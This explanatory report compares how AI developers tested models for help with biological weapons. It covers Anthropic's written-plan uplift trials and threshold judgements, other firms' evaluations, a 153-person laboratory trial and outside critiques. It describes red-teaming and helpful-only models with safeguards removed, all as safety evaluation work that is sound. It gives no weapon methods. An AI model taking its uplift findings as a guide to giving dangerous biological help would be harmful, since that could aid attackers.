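Anthropic also had the model do the task alone five times, using software tools. The resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the participants who had the model. Biologists with PhDs seem to have added little in 16 hours to what the model could write by itself. Five runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that trials with human participants can underestimate what someone could get by letting the model work independently.

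In 2025, Anthropic had treated the protocol trial as evidence about ASL-4, the higher threshold. It now classed the trial as a test for known weapons, because the task involves a virus that scientists have already published research on. This classification fits the task better, and it means that the model's 4.3 critical failures, which would once have raised concern about the higher threshold, are no longer direct evidence about it.

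For novel weapons, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists access to Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 16 hours to write detailed plans for a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have counted even one plan as a notable result if graders thought that the model had substantially improved it and that someone could credibly carry it out, and if the outcome was distinguishable from that of earlier models. No plan met these conditions. Anthropic described no control group for this trial, so the finding depended on graders' ability to recognise the model's contribution.

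More than a dozen specialists in virology and related fields, some with a background in weapons defence, also rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, which met Anthropic's benchmark for CB-1. Only two biology specialists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The benchmark for CB-2 required a 4 from at least a third of the specialists, and from no fewer than three.

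Anthropic found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied strong safeguards anyway. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2 because the model was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. That decision depended on how Anthropic interpreted the threshold. It conceded that on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive. Anthropic took the threshold to mean a much larger step, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording.

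Some interpretation like this is necessary, because otherwise almost any useful research tool would cross the threshold. But the company decided what the rule meant while applying it to a model it had already built, so outsiders have less reason to trust the result than if the company had published a definition beforehand.

In June 2026, Anthropic reached a similar judgement about Claude Sonnet 5. It thought the model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and remained uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. The two trials of Claude Mythos Preview could not have resolved that uncertainty, because Anthropic had recruited biologists without weapons expertise for both.

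## Did other developers run such trials?

In July 2025, Anthropic appeared to be the only large AI developer with a recent human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for such trials at seven developers. It listed one for Anthropic, the May trial of the Claude 4 models, and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

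"None" means the institute found no published trial, so a developer could still have run one privately. The institute did not count OpenAI's January 2024 trial of GPT-4, probably because it focuses on each company's current models.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore relied on other kinds of evidence, while the other four developers had published little evidence of any kind.

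### What later editions found

In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, which covers evidence up to 8 November, the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for running no human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. That fits Anthropic's system cards for the models it released between August and October. Anthropic published its expert trial of Claude Opus 4.5 later in November, too late for that edition.

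The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute found no human uplift trial for any of the developers' current flagship models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For that model, Anthropic relied on automated tests, long tasks the model carried out alone, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. The institute noted that Anthropic had run human trials for Claude Opus 4.6.

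None of these editions covers Amazon, which has since published a planning trial far larger than any of Anthropic's. The institute's comparison is a good guide to the companies it grades, but not a complete list of trials.

### OpenAI

No controlled human trial of OpenAI's 2025 models was found. The institute's "None" in July covered both deep research, a research assistant released in February, and o3, a reasoning model released in April. When OpenAI released deep research, it warned that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A model that could give such help would be rated "High" in biology under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's RSP.

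In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added automated monitors that screen conversations about biology and can block answers. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August.

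Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's evidence included a human trial, while OpenAI relied on tests of the model and expert judgement.

It is unclear whether GPT-5 is an exception. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since releasing the GPT-5 system card. This could mean that OpenAI mentioned a trial in that card and then stopped, or only that the institute had found no mention from that date onwards.

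OpenAI's tests also involve people, but as a baseline for the model's scores. According to the institute, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, with 19 people with doctorates on 108 questions about laboratory protocols. In another test, with questions about 52 protocols that experts had written out, OpenAI compared the model's score with 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 people with doctorates.

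Unlike a control group, a human baseline of this kind shows whether the model knows more than an expert, not how much a novice would gain by using the model. The baseline is far cheaper than a controlled trial, though, because the experts take the test once and OpenAI can compare every later model with their scores.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm if a model had no safeguards. The first level for CBRN weapons is the ability to give significant help to attackers with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind also uses an alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the level.

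Google DeepMind gave its evidence for the end of 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the biology part combined several kinds of test:

- multiple-choice quizzes, including SecureBio's virology test;
- open-ended questions written for attackers with different levels of skill and resources;
- red-teaming scenarios for each stage of an attack, which experts compared with what the web provides;
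- testing by outside organisations;
- preliminary results from a laboratory trial run by Panoplia Laboratories.

The comparison with the web comes closest to Anthropic's design, and it rightly measures what the model adds to public information. But the institute does not describe two groups of people working on the same task, so the comparison seems to assess the model's answers rather than what people did with them.

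The Panoplia trial, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund, randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did physical laboratory work instead of writing a plan. Google DeepMind therefore had evidence from a human trial, though the trial was not its own and covered several models at once. A shared trial spreads the cost among developers and makes it harder for any of them to choose a convenient design, but a result for a group of models does not show how much each one contributed. The Panoplia trial was also of little direct use for judging Gemini 3 Pro, because participants had used an earlier model.

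According to the institute, Google DeepMind placed the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, below both the CBRN capability level and the alert threshold. The company concluded that the model could give highly accurate and actionable information, but its instructions for critical stages were still not novel, complete or detailed enough to help attackers significantly. That conclusion is about how complete the model's answers are, while Anthropic's trials measured something related but let participants fill gaps in the answers with their own research.

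### Amazon's 2025 "uplift study"

Amazon said it had used uplift studies to evaluate Nova Premier, its most capable model in mid-2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the biology study, which did not compare people with and without the model.

The consultancy Nemesys Insights gave Nova Premier 120 prompts, half in each of two areas of biology. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 without seeing one another's scores. The report describes the scoring as blind but doesn't specify whether the experts knew which system had produced the responses. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely not answer.

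The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon released the model with its existing protections, which included training to refuse, content filters and continuous monitoring.

This evidence does not match the threshold it was meant to test. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets the CBRN threshold at material uplift beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Testing for uplift requires comparing results with and without the model, and Amazon measured only one of these conditions. An answer could score 8.7 for accuracy whether it is on the first page of a web search or would save a novice a month of work.

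Amazon also tested the model with its refusals in place. The results therefore depend on both Nova Premier's knowledge and how often it refused to answer, an ambiguity that also affected RAND's trial. Krishna and colleagues' automated tests involved no human participants, but they show that Nova Premier improved on its predecessor, Nova Pro. It scored 48% against Nova Pro's 34% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and 23% against 10% on a harder test with open-ended answers.

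Krishna and colleagues called the Nemesys study exploratory and limited, and promised more rigorous studies of later models. Amazon published a more rigorous study of a later model the following year.

### Amazon's trial with 527 participants

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a controlled trial of an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. The 527 participants each wrote an attack plan for one of the four CBRN domains. (The published group sizes add up to 531, a small discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

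The biology part had 139 participants in three groups:

- 45 planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second;
- 45 planned without the model and then stopped;
- 49 had the model from the start.

This design measures two effects. Comparing the 49 people who started with the model to the 90 who started without it shows how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing the first group's two versions shows how much it helps someone improve an existing plan. Anthropic's trials measured only the first effect.

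In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve their work when they get another day, so some of the apparent benefit could come from the extra time. The trial could have separated the model's effect from the effect of extra time by asking the 45 people who stopped after one day to revise their plans with only a search engine.

Amazon published many of the details that Anthropic left out. Novices in the biology part had passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined them when their scores differed by more than a set amount. Amazon also tried to make the groups similar in their experience with language models.

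Amazon's trial was also more precise. If individual scores vary by the same amount in both studies, the uncertainty in the difference between its two main biology groups is about 2.7 times smaller than in an Anthropic trial with nine people in each group.

Amazon counted a model as providing "material uplift" only if people with the model scored higher than people without it by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure of plan quality. The difference also had to be statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Because this rule uses a difference in points, it avoids the ceiling that made Anthropic's 5× threshold unreachable.

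No biology measure met the rule, so Gupta and colleagues reported no material uplift in that domain. The model may still have helped. If its true effect on a measure were exactly 10 points out of 100, the measured effect would fall below 10 about half the time by chance, and the significance test would reject some of the remaining results. Testing several measures raises the chance of detecting uplift, but requiring success on both new and revised plans lowers it somewhat. The rule suits a developer that wants strong proof before it declares a model dangerous. Under a policy like Anthropic's, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, the useful number would be the largest uplift consistent with the data.

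Gupta and colleagues also asked experts whether the model's instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. About 19% of the assisted biology plans received that rating or better, above the 10% warning level Amazon had set. Nearly all assisted plans (96%) involved interactive technical instruction. But the experts' estimates of the plans' chances of success stayed below levels Amazon had derived from past attempts by real attackers. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without improving novices' plans enough to meet Amazon's definition of material uplift. This is a good reason to doubt that expert ratings like those for Nova Premier can replace a trial.

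Only the radiological domain met the rule. Amazon added training examples aimed at the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the tests. The model then no longer exceeded the thresholds. Anthropic had also tested its safeguards in a human trial, but with eight people in each group.

The paper's account of earlier work is less reliable than its own trial. Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's 2024 evaluation had no control group or randomisation, but it had both.

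### Meta and xAI

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published trial from Meta. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it said it had tested whether the model could make attackers more capable, but it published no results, and outsiders cannot tell how it ran the tests. The omission matters more for Llama 4 than it would for Claude because Meta let anyone download the model's weights, and people with the weights can remove the safeguards.

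Meta published much more about Muse Spark, which replaced Llama 4 in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta tested a helpful-only version on scientific knowledge, laboratory problem-solving and longer tasks with biology software. Meta rated the unprotected model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. It rated the risk remaining after safeguards "moderate or lower". The institute found no mention of a human uplift trial.

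xAI's card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, has neither a human trial nor a risk rating. The institute's summary lists tests of general knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, reading scientific papers, genetic cloning and chemistry, with some human baselines. xAI ran tests of dangerous knowledge on versions without safeguards, and Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4. Because xAI did not assign the model to a tier, readers cannot tell what score would have changed its decision. The institute's reviewers made the same complaint about xAI's framework, in which no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

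### The evidence side by side

The table lists the main evidence on biology for each developer, with Claude Opus 4 for comparison.

| Developer and model | Did it compare people with and without the model? | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Yes. Written acquisition plans averaged 63% with the model and 25% without | Virology tasks, a quiz and questioning by experts | Could not rule out the threshold; applied ASL-3 |
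| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent (2025) | No published trial found | Model tests and expert judgement | Treated as High as a precaution, with extra monitoring |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | No trial of its own found; it used early results from Panoplia's laboratory trial | Quizzes, open-ended questions and red-teaming against a web baseline | Successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed below the capability level |
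| Amazon: Nova Premier (2025) | No | Experts scored responses to 120 prompts; automated tests | Released with existing safeguards |
| Amazon: unnamed model (published 2026) | Yes. 139 people wrote plans in the biology part, with no material uplift | Expert ratings of the model's instruction | Extra safeguards and retesting for radiological risks |
| Meta: Llama 4 (2025) | No published trial found | Tests without published results | Released with downloadable weights |
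| xAI: Grok 4.1 (2025) | No published trial found | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests | No risk tier assigned |

### Two routes to stronger safeguards

A developer can decide that a model requires more protection without running a human trial, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and Meta did with Muse Spark. A few high test scores and concerns from some experts are enough if the developer is willing to act on suspicion.

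Trials are more useful when a developer wants to do without stronger safeguards. The developer then has to explain why high test scores don't make those safeguards necessary, and the best explanation is that real people gained little from the model. Anthropic could argue this for Claude Sonnet 4, despite its inconclusive virology scores. Amazon's study of Nova Premier had no control group, so Amazon could not make the same argument in 2025.

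Outsiders can also criticize different things under the two routes. Anthropic published both its limit and its result for Claude Opus 4, so anyone could see how close the two figures were and estimate the margin of error. But nobody outside the company could repeat the trial without the rubric, a helpful-only model and several dozen participants.

Model tests are easier to repeat than trials. Some use questions from public benchmarks, such as the laboratory protocol questions that both OpenAI and Amazon used. An outside researcher can run these on a released model for a small fraction of the cost of a trial. The researcher's scores may be lower than the developer's if the released model refuses some questions. OpenAI also had SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test GPT-5.5.

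With this approach, outsiders cannot check the step from scores to a decision. GPT-5.5 scored above human baselines on some knowledge tests but below OpenAI's thresholds on tests of more independent laboratory and design work. OpenAI treated it as High, one level below Critical. Someone who gave the knowledge tests more weight, or thought the thresholds were too high, could reach a different conclusion from the same scores, and no single published number would show who was right. A trial also involves judgement, particularly in choosing the threshold, but leaves less room for judgement after the results are known.

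There has been little independent checking of developers' own work by either route. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers and found no mention at any of them of outside experts who had verified the company's dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of them. Amazon, which the institute did not grade, had asked Nemesys for an outside assessment of Nova Premier. Four Nemesys specialists later co-authored Amazon's large trial. Their expertise probably improved the trial, but as co-authors they were no longer outside reviewers.

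The institute's own panel did not treat human trials as essential. Its 2026 edition names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and work with outside testers, although the institute had found no recent human trial there. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lists human uplift studies as one of several examples of suitable methods.

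Amazon's trial shows that a developer can publish its definition of a novice, its group sizes, its grading procedure and its decision rule without releasing the plans. However, Amazon did not name the model, so customers cannot connect the result to a product they use. Readers know which models Anthropic tested but have far less information about how it ran its trials.

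## Does a better written plan mean more success in a laboratory?

A graded plan shows what someone can write in two days. A better plan makes its writer more dangerous only if they can also carry it out. Anthropic called written trials "imperfect proxies" for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. A laboratory trial with 153 novices has since tested hands-on skill directly and found much less uplift than Anthropic's written trials did.

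### What a written plan leaves out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words. Anthropic includes both physical skills, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready, and unwritten advice, such as a step that experienced people take but protocols omit. A chatbot may be able to pass on unwritten advice, but physical skills usually take practice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that untrained people are often held back more by a lack of skill than of knowledge. In early tests there, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An expert grading a written plan might miss that mistake, which is immediately obvious to someone standing at the machine.

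A written trial could overestimate or underestimate a model's help because it leaves out the laboratory work. It would overestimate the help if the model writes good protocols but cannot teach someone to follow them, and underestimate it if the model is most useful for working out why an experiment went wrong.

### Anthropic's pilot in 2024

In 2024, Anthropic asked eight people to carry out basic biology protocols in a laboratory. Some had a version of Claude, and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone, including the control group, did "surprisingly well".

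The lack of uplift in the pilot is a reason to doubt the danger. However, people did well without help, which is a reason for concern because it suggests that tacit knowledge may not be much of an obstacle. Anthropic saw hints of this in the pilot, but accepted that it gave no strong evidence about uplift either way.

The pilot was too easy and too small to support either argument. If the control group completes nearly every task, the assisted group has little room to do better. The Los Alamos study therefore recommends tasks that few or no people in the control group can finish. Success with basic protocols is also weak evidence that people could manage difficult ones. If Anthropic split its eight participants evenly, even four successes with Claude and one without would not have been statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.07).

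A Los Alamos pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience had similar problems. Three of the five who had access to ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, and staff helped people who got stuck.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial, and Google DeepMind used the trial's early results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods.

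The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that could use only the internet, and 77 to an assisted group that could also use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

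Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group. Only four people in that group reported using AI at any point, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The five tasks represented parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

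### Who sponsored the trial

In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The Active Site trial is almost certainly that study, although neither Anthropic nor the forum named Active Site when they announced it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large study of novices doing a multi-step laboratory procedure, with an internet-only control group and an advisory board that would review the results before publication. The study by Hong and colleagues matches this description. The only visible difference is that the forum mentioned a single AI model, while participants in the study could use many. Hong and colleagues name the forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as funders, and thank Anthropic employees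 for help with the study's design and operations.

The forum's members therefore helped pay for a test of their own products. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board, which authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The team registered the trial in advance, wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group, and published the code. These measures make it hard for a sponsor to steer the result, but they do not remove the conflict of interest.

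### What the trial found

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The table combines their estimates with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The uplift multiples here compare success rates instead of average scores.

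| Outcome | Control group | Assisted group | Uplift multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79× | 0.24–2.62× |
| Core task: growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25× | 0.97–1.62× |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85× | 0.42–1.69× |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54× | 0.72–3.29× |
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05× | 0.89–1.25× |
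| Extra task: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58× | 0.57–4.43× |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the assisted group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates at this task was significant (80% against 63%, p = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

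The main result is fragile because only nine people completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the assisted group would have changed the multiple from 0.79× to 1.18×. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

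Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true multiplier is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. It is still the best available summary, and it suggests that the benefit is modest and that a very large one is unlikely.

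The result surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median predictions were 12% for the control group and 27% for the assisted group, implying an uplift of about 2.3×. The virologists overestimated both groups the most, with medians of 30% and 40%.

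### Why the models did not help more

People in the assisted group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But for assembling DNA, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with models submitted their first supply requests sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the correct supplies.

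An expert might have caught these errors, but a novice often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one or doesn't know what to ask next. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn physical skills better by watching than by reading.

Some participants may also have used the models poorly. On the OpenAI and Google services, where the researchers could count uploads, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

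In a post published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' ability together. It could therefore underestimate what more practised users would achieve.

### Comparing the laboratory result with 2.53×

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, the model behind Anthropic's 2.53× result, but they completed the core tasks no more often than participants without it. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's trial assessed written plans, while the laboratory trial measured whether people completed the tasks.

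| | Anthropic's written trial | Active Site's laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Plan how to acquire a weapon | Carry out laboratory tasks with supplied materials |
| Main outcome | Rubric score, with credit for partial success | Completing all three core tasks |
| Participants | 8 to 10 per group | 76 and 77 |
| Time | Up to two days | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Models | Claude with safeguards removed | Models from three developers, with safety classifiers off |

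The two trials tested tasks that hardly overlap. Anthropic's trial was entirely about acquisition, which Active Site's participants never faced because Active Site supplied the materials and a working laboratory. A model could help a great deal with planning but only a little with laboratory work.

The trials also score partial success differently. When Hong and colleagues tracked how far people got, the assisted group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, which looks more like Anthropic's result. Anthropic's trial would also have shown no difference if it had counted only plans without critical failures.

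The difference in time limits may also explain some of the gap, since the control group had much longer to catch up in eight weeks than in two days.

Differences between the models probably matter less. Anthropic used a helpful-only model, while Active Site turned off the safety classifiers but did not describe its models as helpful-only. The laboratory tasks were harmless, so refusals should have been a smaller problem than in a trial about weapons. But Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text that participants generated with AI, so the laboratory result does not measure the effect of Claude Opus 4 alone.

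*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another study of novices, found that access to models raised accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16× is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two percentages. The exception to these gains was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 0.58 and the assisted group 0.53. Large gains on short questions therefore don't guarantee gains on longer work, even when that work is done entirely on a computer.

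Anthropic based its 2.8× limit on an analysis of real-world uplift, so the limit is arguably more relevant to a laboratory trial than to a written one. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the intervals for the core tasks and for a typical task both have an upper end of 2.62×, just below the limit. That is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the trial left out acquisition and tested separate tasks instead of one continuous project.

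No participant in these trials was asked to write a plan and then carry it out. A trial that included both steps, using a harmless procedure, would show directly whether people with higher-scoring plans are more successful in the laboratory.

### From laboratory success to risk

Even a large gain in the laboratory might not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the control group. Given this fivefold gain, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The smaller increase may be partly because the question covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones.

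The actual results changed opinions less. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to replace written ones before a release. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests developers rely on in between.

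## Did outside readers think the evidence justified the decisions?

Most of the outside readers who studied the May 2025 evidence agreed with putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, even when they thought the evidence was weak. They were less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons for clearing Claude Sonnet 4, and with the company setting, running and interpreting its own test. Other critics, who rarely discussed the trials, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear for its own benefit.

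### Whether the evidence was too thin for ASL-3

Writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, about three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, Anson Ho and Arden Berg concluded that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. But they found Anthropic "largely justified" in applying ASL-3.

Ho and Berg started with benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that does badly on a benchmark probably adds little risk, but one that does well may be dangerous, or the benchmark may be too unlike real work to show whether it is. In one common test, models look for errors that the test's designers have inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

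They had more confidence in SecureBio's virology test, which targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and they disputed Anthropic's description of it as saturated. Claude had scored above the expert average of 22.1%, but the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. The test can no longer help show that a model is safe once the model beats experts, which supports Anthropic's description, but more than half the marks were still available, so the test could still distinguish between stronger models.

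Ho and Berg found the acquisition trial harder to interpret because Anthropic had not published the rubric or explained its thresholds, one of which seemed to require a score of 125%. They also noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini, which they considered broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, would do in the same trial. Without that comparison, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's safeguards were blocking help that people could easily get elsewhere.

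Anthropic seems to have accepted part of the criticism. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point about 125% in his May 2025 post *Claude 4 You*. Someone who appears to work at Anthropic replied that the company measured uplift in many ways and knew this metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out", but did not explain where the 5× threshold came from.

Ho and Berg then considered two reasons people give for doubting that language models add much biological risk. The first is that weapons development takes hands-on skill, and the second is that it takes laboratories and equipment that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The existing tests barely covered either obstacle. Ho and Berg thought the first objection was somewhat overstated, because virologists did not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles. They noted in response to the second that many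 people already have access to suitable facilities.

Ho and Berg expected that only physical trials could fully answer the sceptics. They warned that a trial that supplies a laboratory could exaggerate uplift, while a short one with poorly motivated participants could understate it. The later trial with 153 novices supplied a laboratory and still found little benefit from mid-2025 models. That result supports the sceptics on hands-on skill more than Ho and Berg's review did.

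Anthropic's policy required the company to rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, so weak evidence was a reason for stronger safeguards even without proof of danger. Ho and Berg agreed that Anthropic could not rule this out, because the tests covered a decent share of the path to a weapon and left the risk plausible.

Under this rule, a developer with poor tests can justify almost any precaution, and the public may never learn whether it was necessary. To address this, Ho and Berg proposed making the tests harder and publishing more about them. They also suggested running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of before each release.

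### Whether the precaution went far enough

Thin evidence was a problem for the decision on Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model, but not for the one on Claude Opus 4. The burden of proof was on ruling out ASL-3, which Anthropic claimed to have done only for Sonnet 4.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic for reporting that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern without saying which results that conclusion depended on. Anthropic repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman objected that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

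He also found an inconsistency between the two system cards. In February, Anthropic said its version of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. In May, it reported that the new models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its February statement.

Anthropic's decision was reasonable given the 1.70× uplift and the judgement of Deloitte's specialists, which were better evidence than the comparison with Opus 4. But readers had to infer this argument from the system card. The exemption also did not last long, since Anthropic released the next model in the line, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3.

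One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that test scores exaggerated how useful models would be in practice because the models lacked long-term memory and could not keep learning as they worked. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic would then treat one of its two new models as potentially dangerous and clear the other.

Mowshowitz had been following the trials since February, when he reviewed the Claude 3.7 Sonnet results in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025). He noted that the uplift of 2.1× was below Anthropic's limit, "but not by all that much". He also worried that participants had less supporting software than users would soon have. Overall, he thought that the model looked safe but that the danger zone was close.

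None of the other readers quoted in his review called for ASL-3 in February. They concentrated on Anthropic's warning that its next model might need it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thought OpenAI had said basically the same thing, less directly, about its o3-mini model. Luca Righetti, who later worked on the trial with 153 novices, praised both companies for publishing their results and investing in safeguards.

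In *Claude 4 You*, published in May, Mowshowitz strongly supported the decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. He argued that "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in", and that a company that might soon need protections should already have them. He thought Anthropic would probably decide later that the model had not needed ASL-3. He said this would show the system was working, because an organisation that never applies too much security and then relaxes it is not applying enough.

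If uncertainty alone is enough to justify ASL-3, Anthropic arguably should have applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model's score on the long virology task was also inconclusive, and senior members of the safety team reportedly had concerns about its release. This is the best argument that the precaution came late. But the specialists had concluded that ASL-3 was unnecessary, and Deloitte's updated rubric later lowered the model's measured uplift from 2.1× to 1.53×, which makes the February decision look safer than it did at the time.

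### Whether a developer should judge its own test

Ho and Berg wrote that outsiders mostly had to take developers' results on trust. They thought a developer might have an incentive to test too gently or report too little, because finding a dangerous capability creates extra work and delays. Stein-Perlman wrote that nothing held companies accountable for running or interpreting their tests well. He wanted developers to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, and he thought this should be easy to do.

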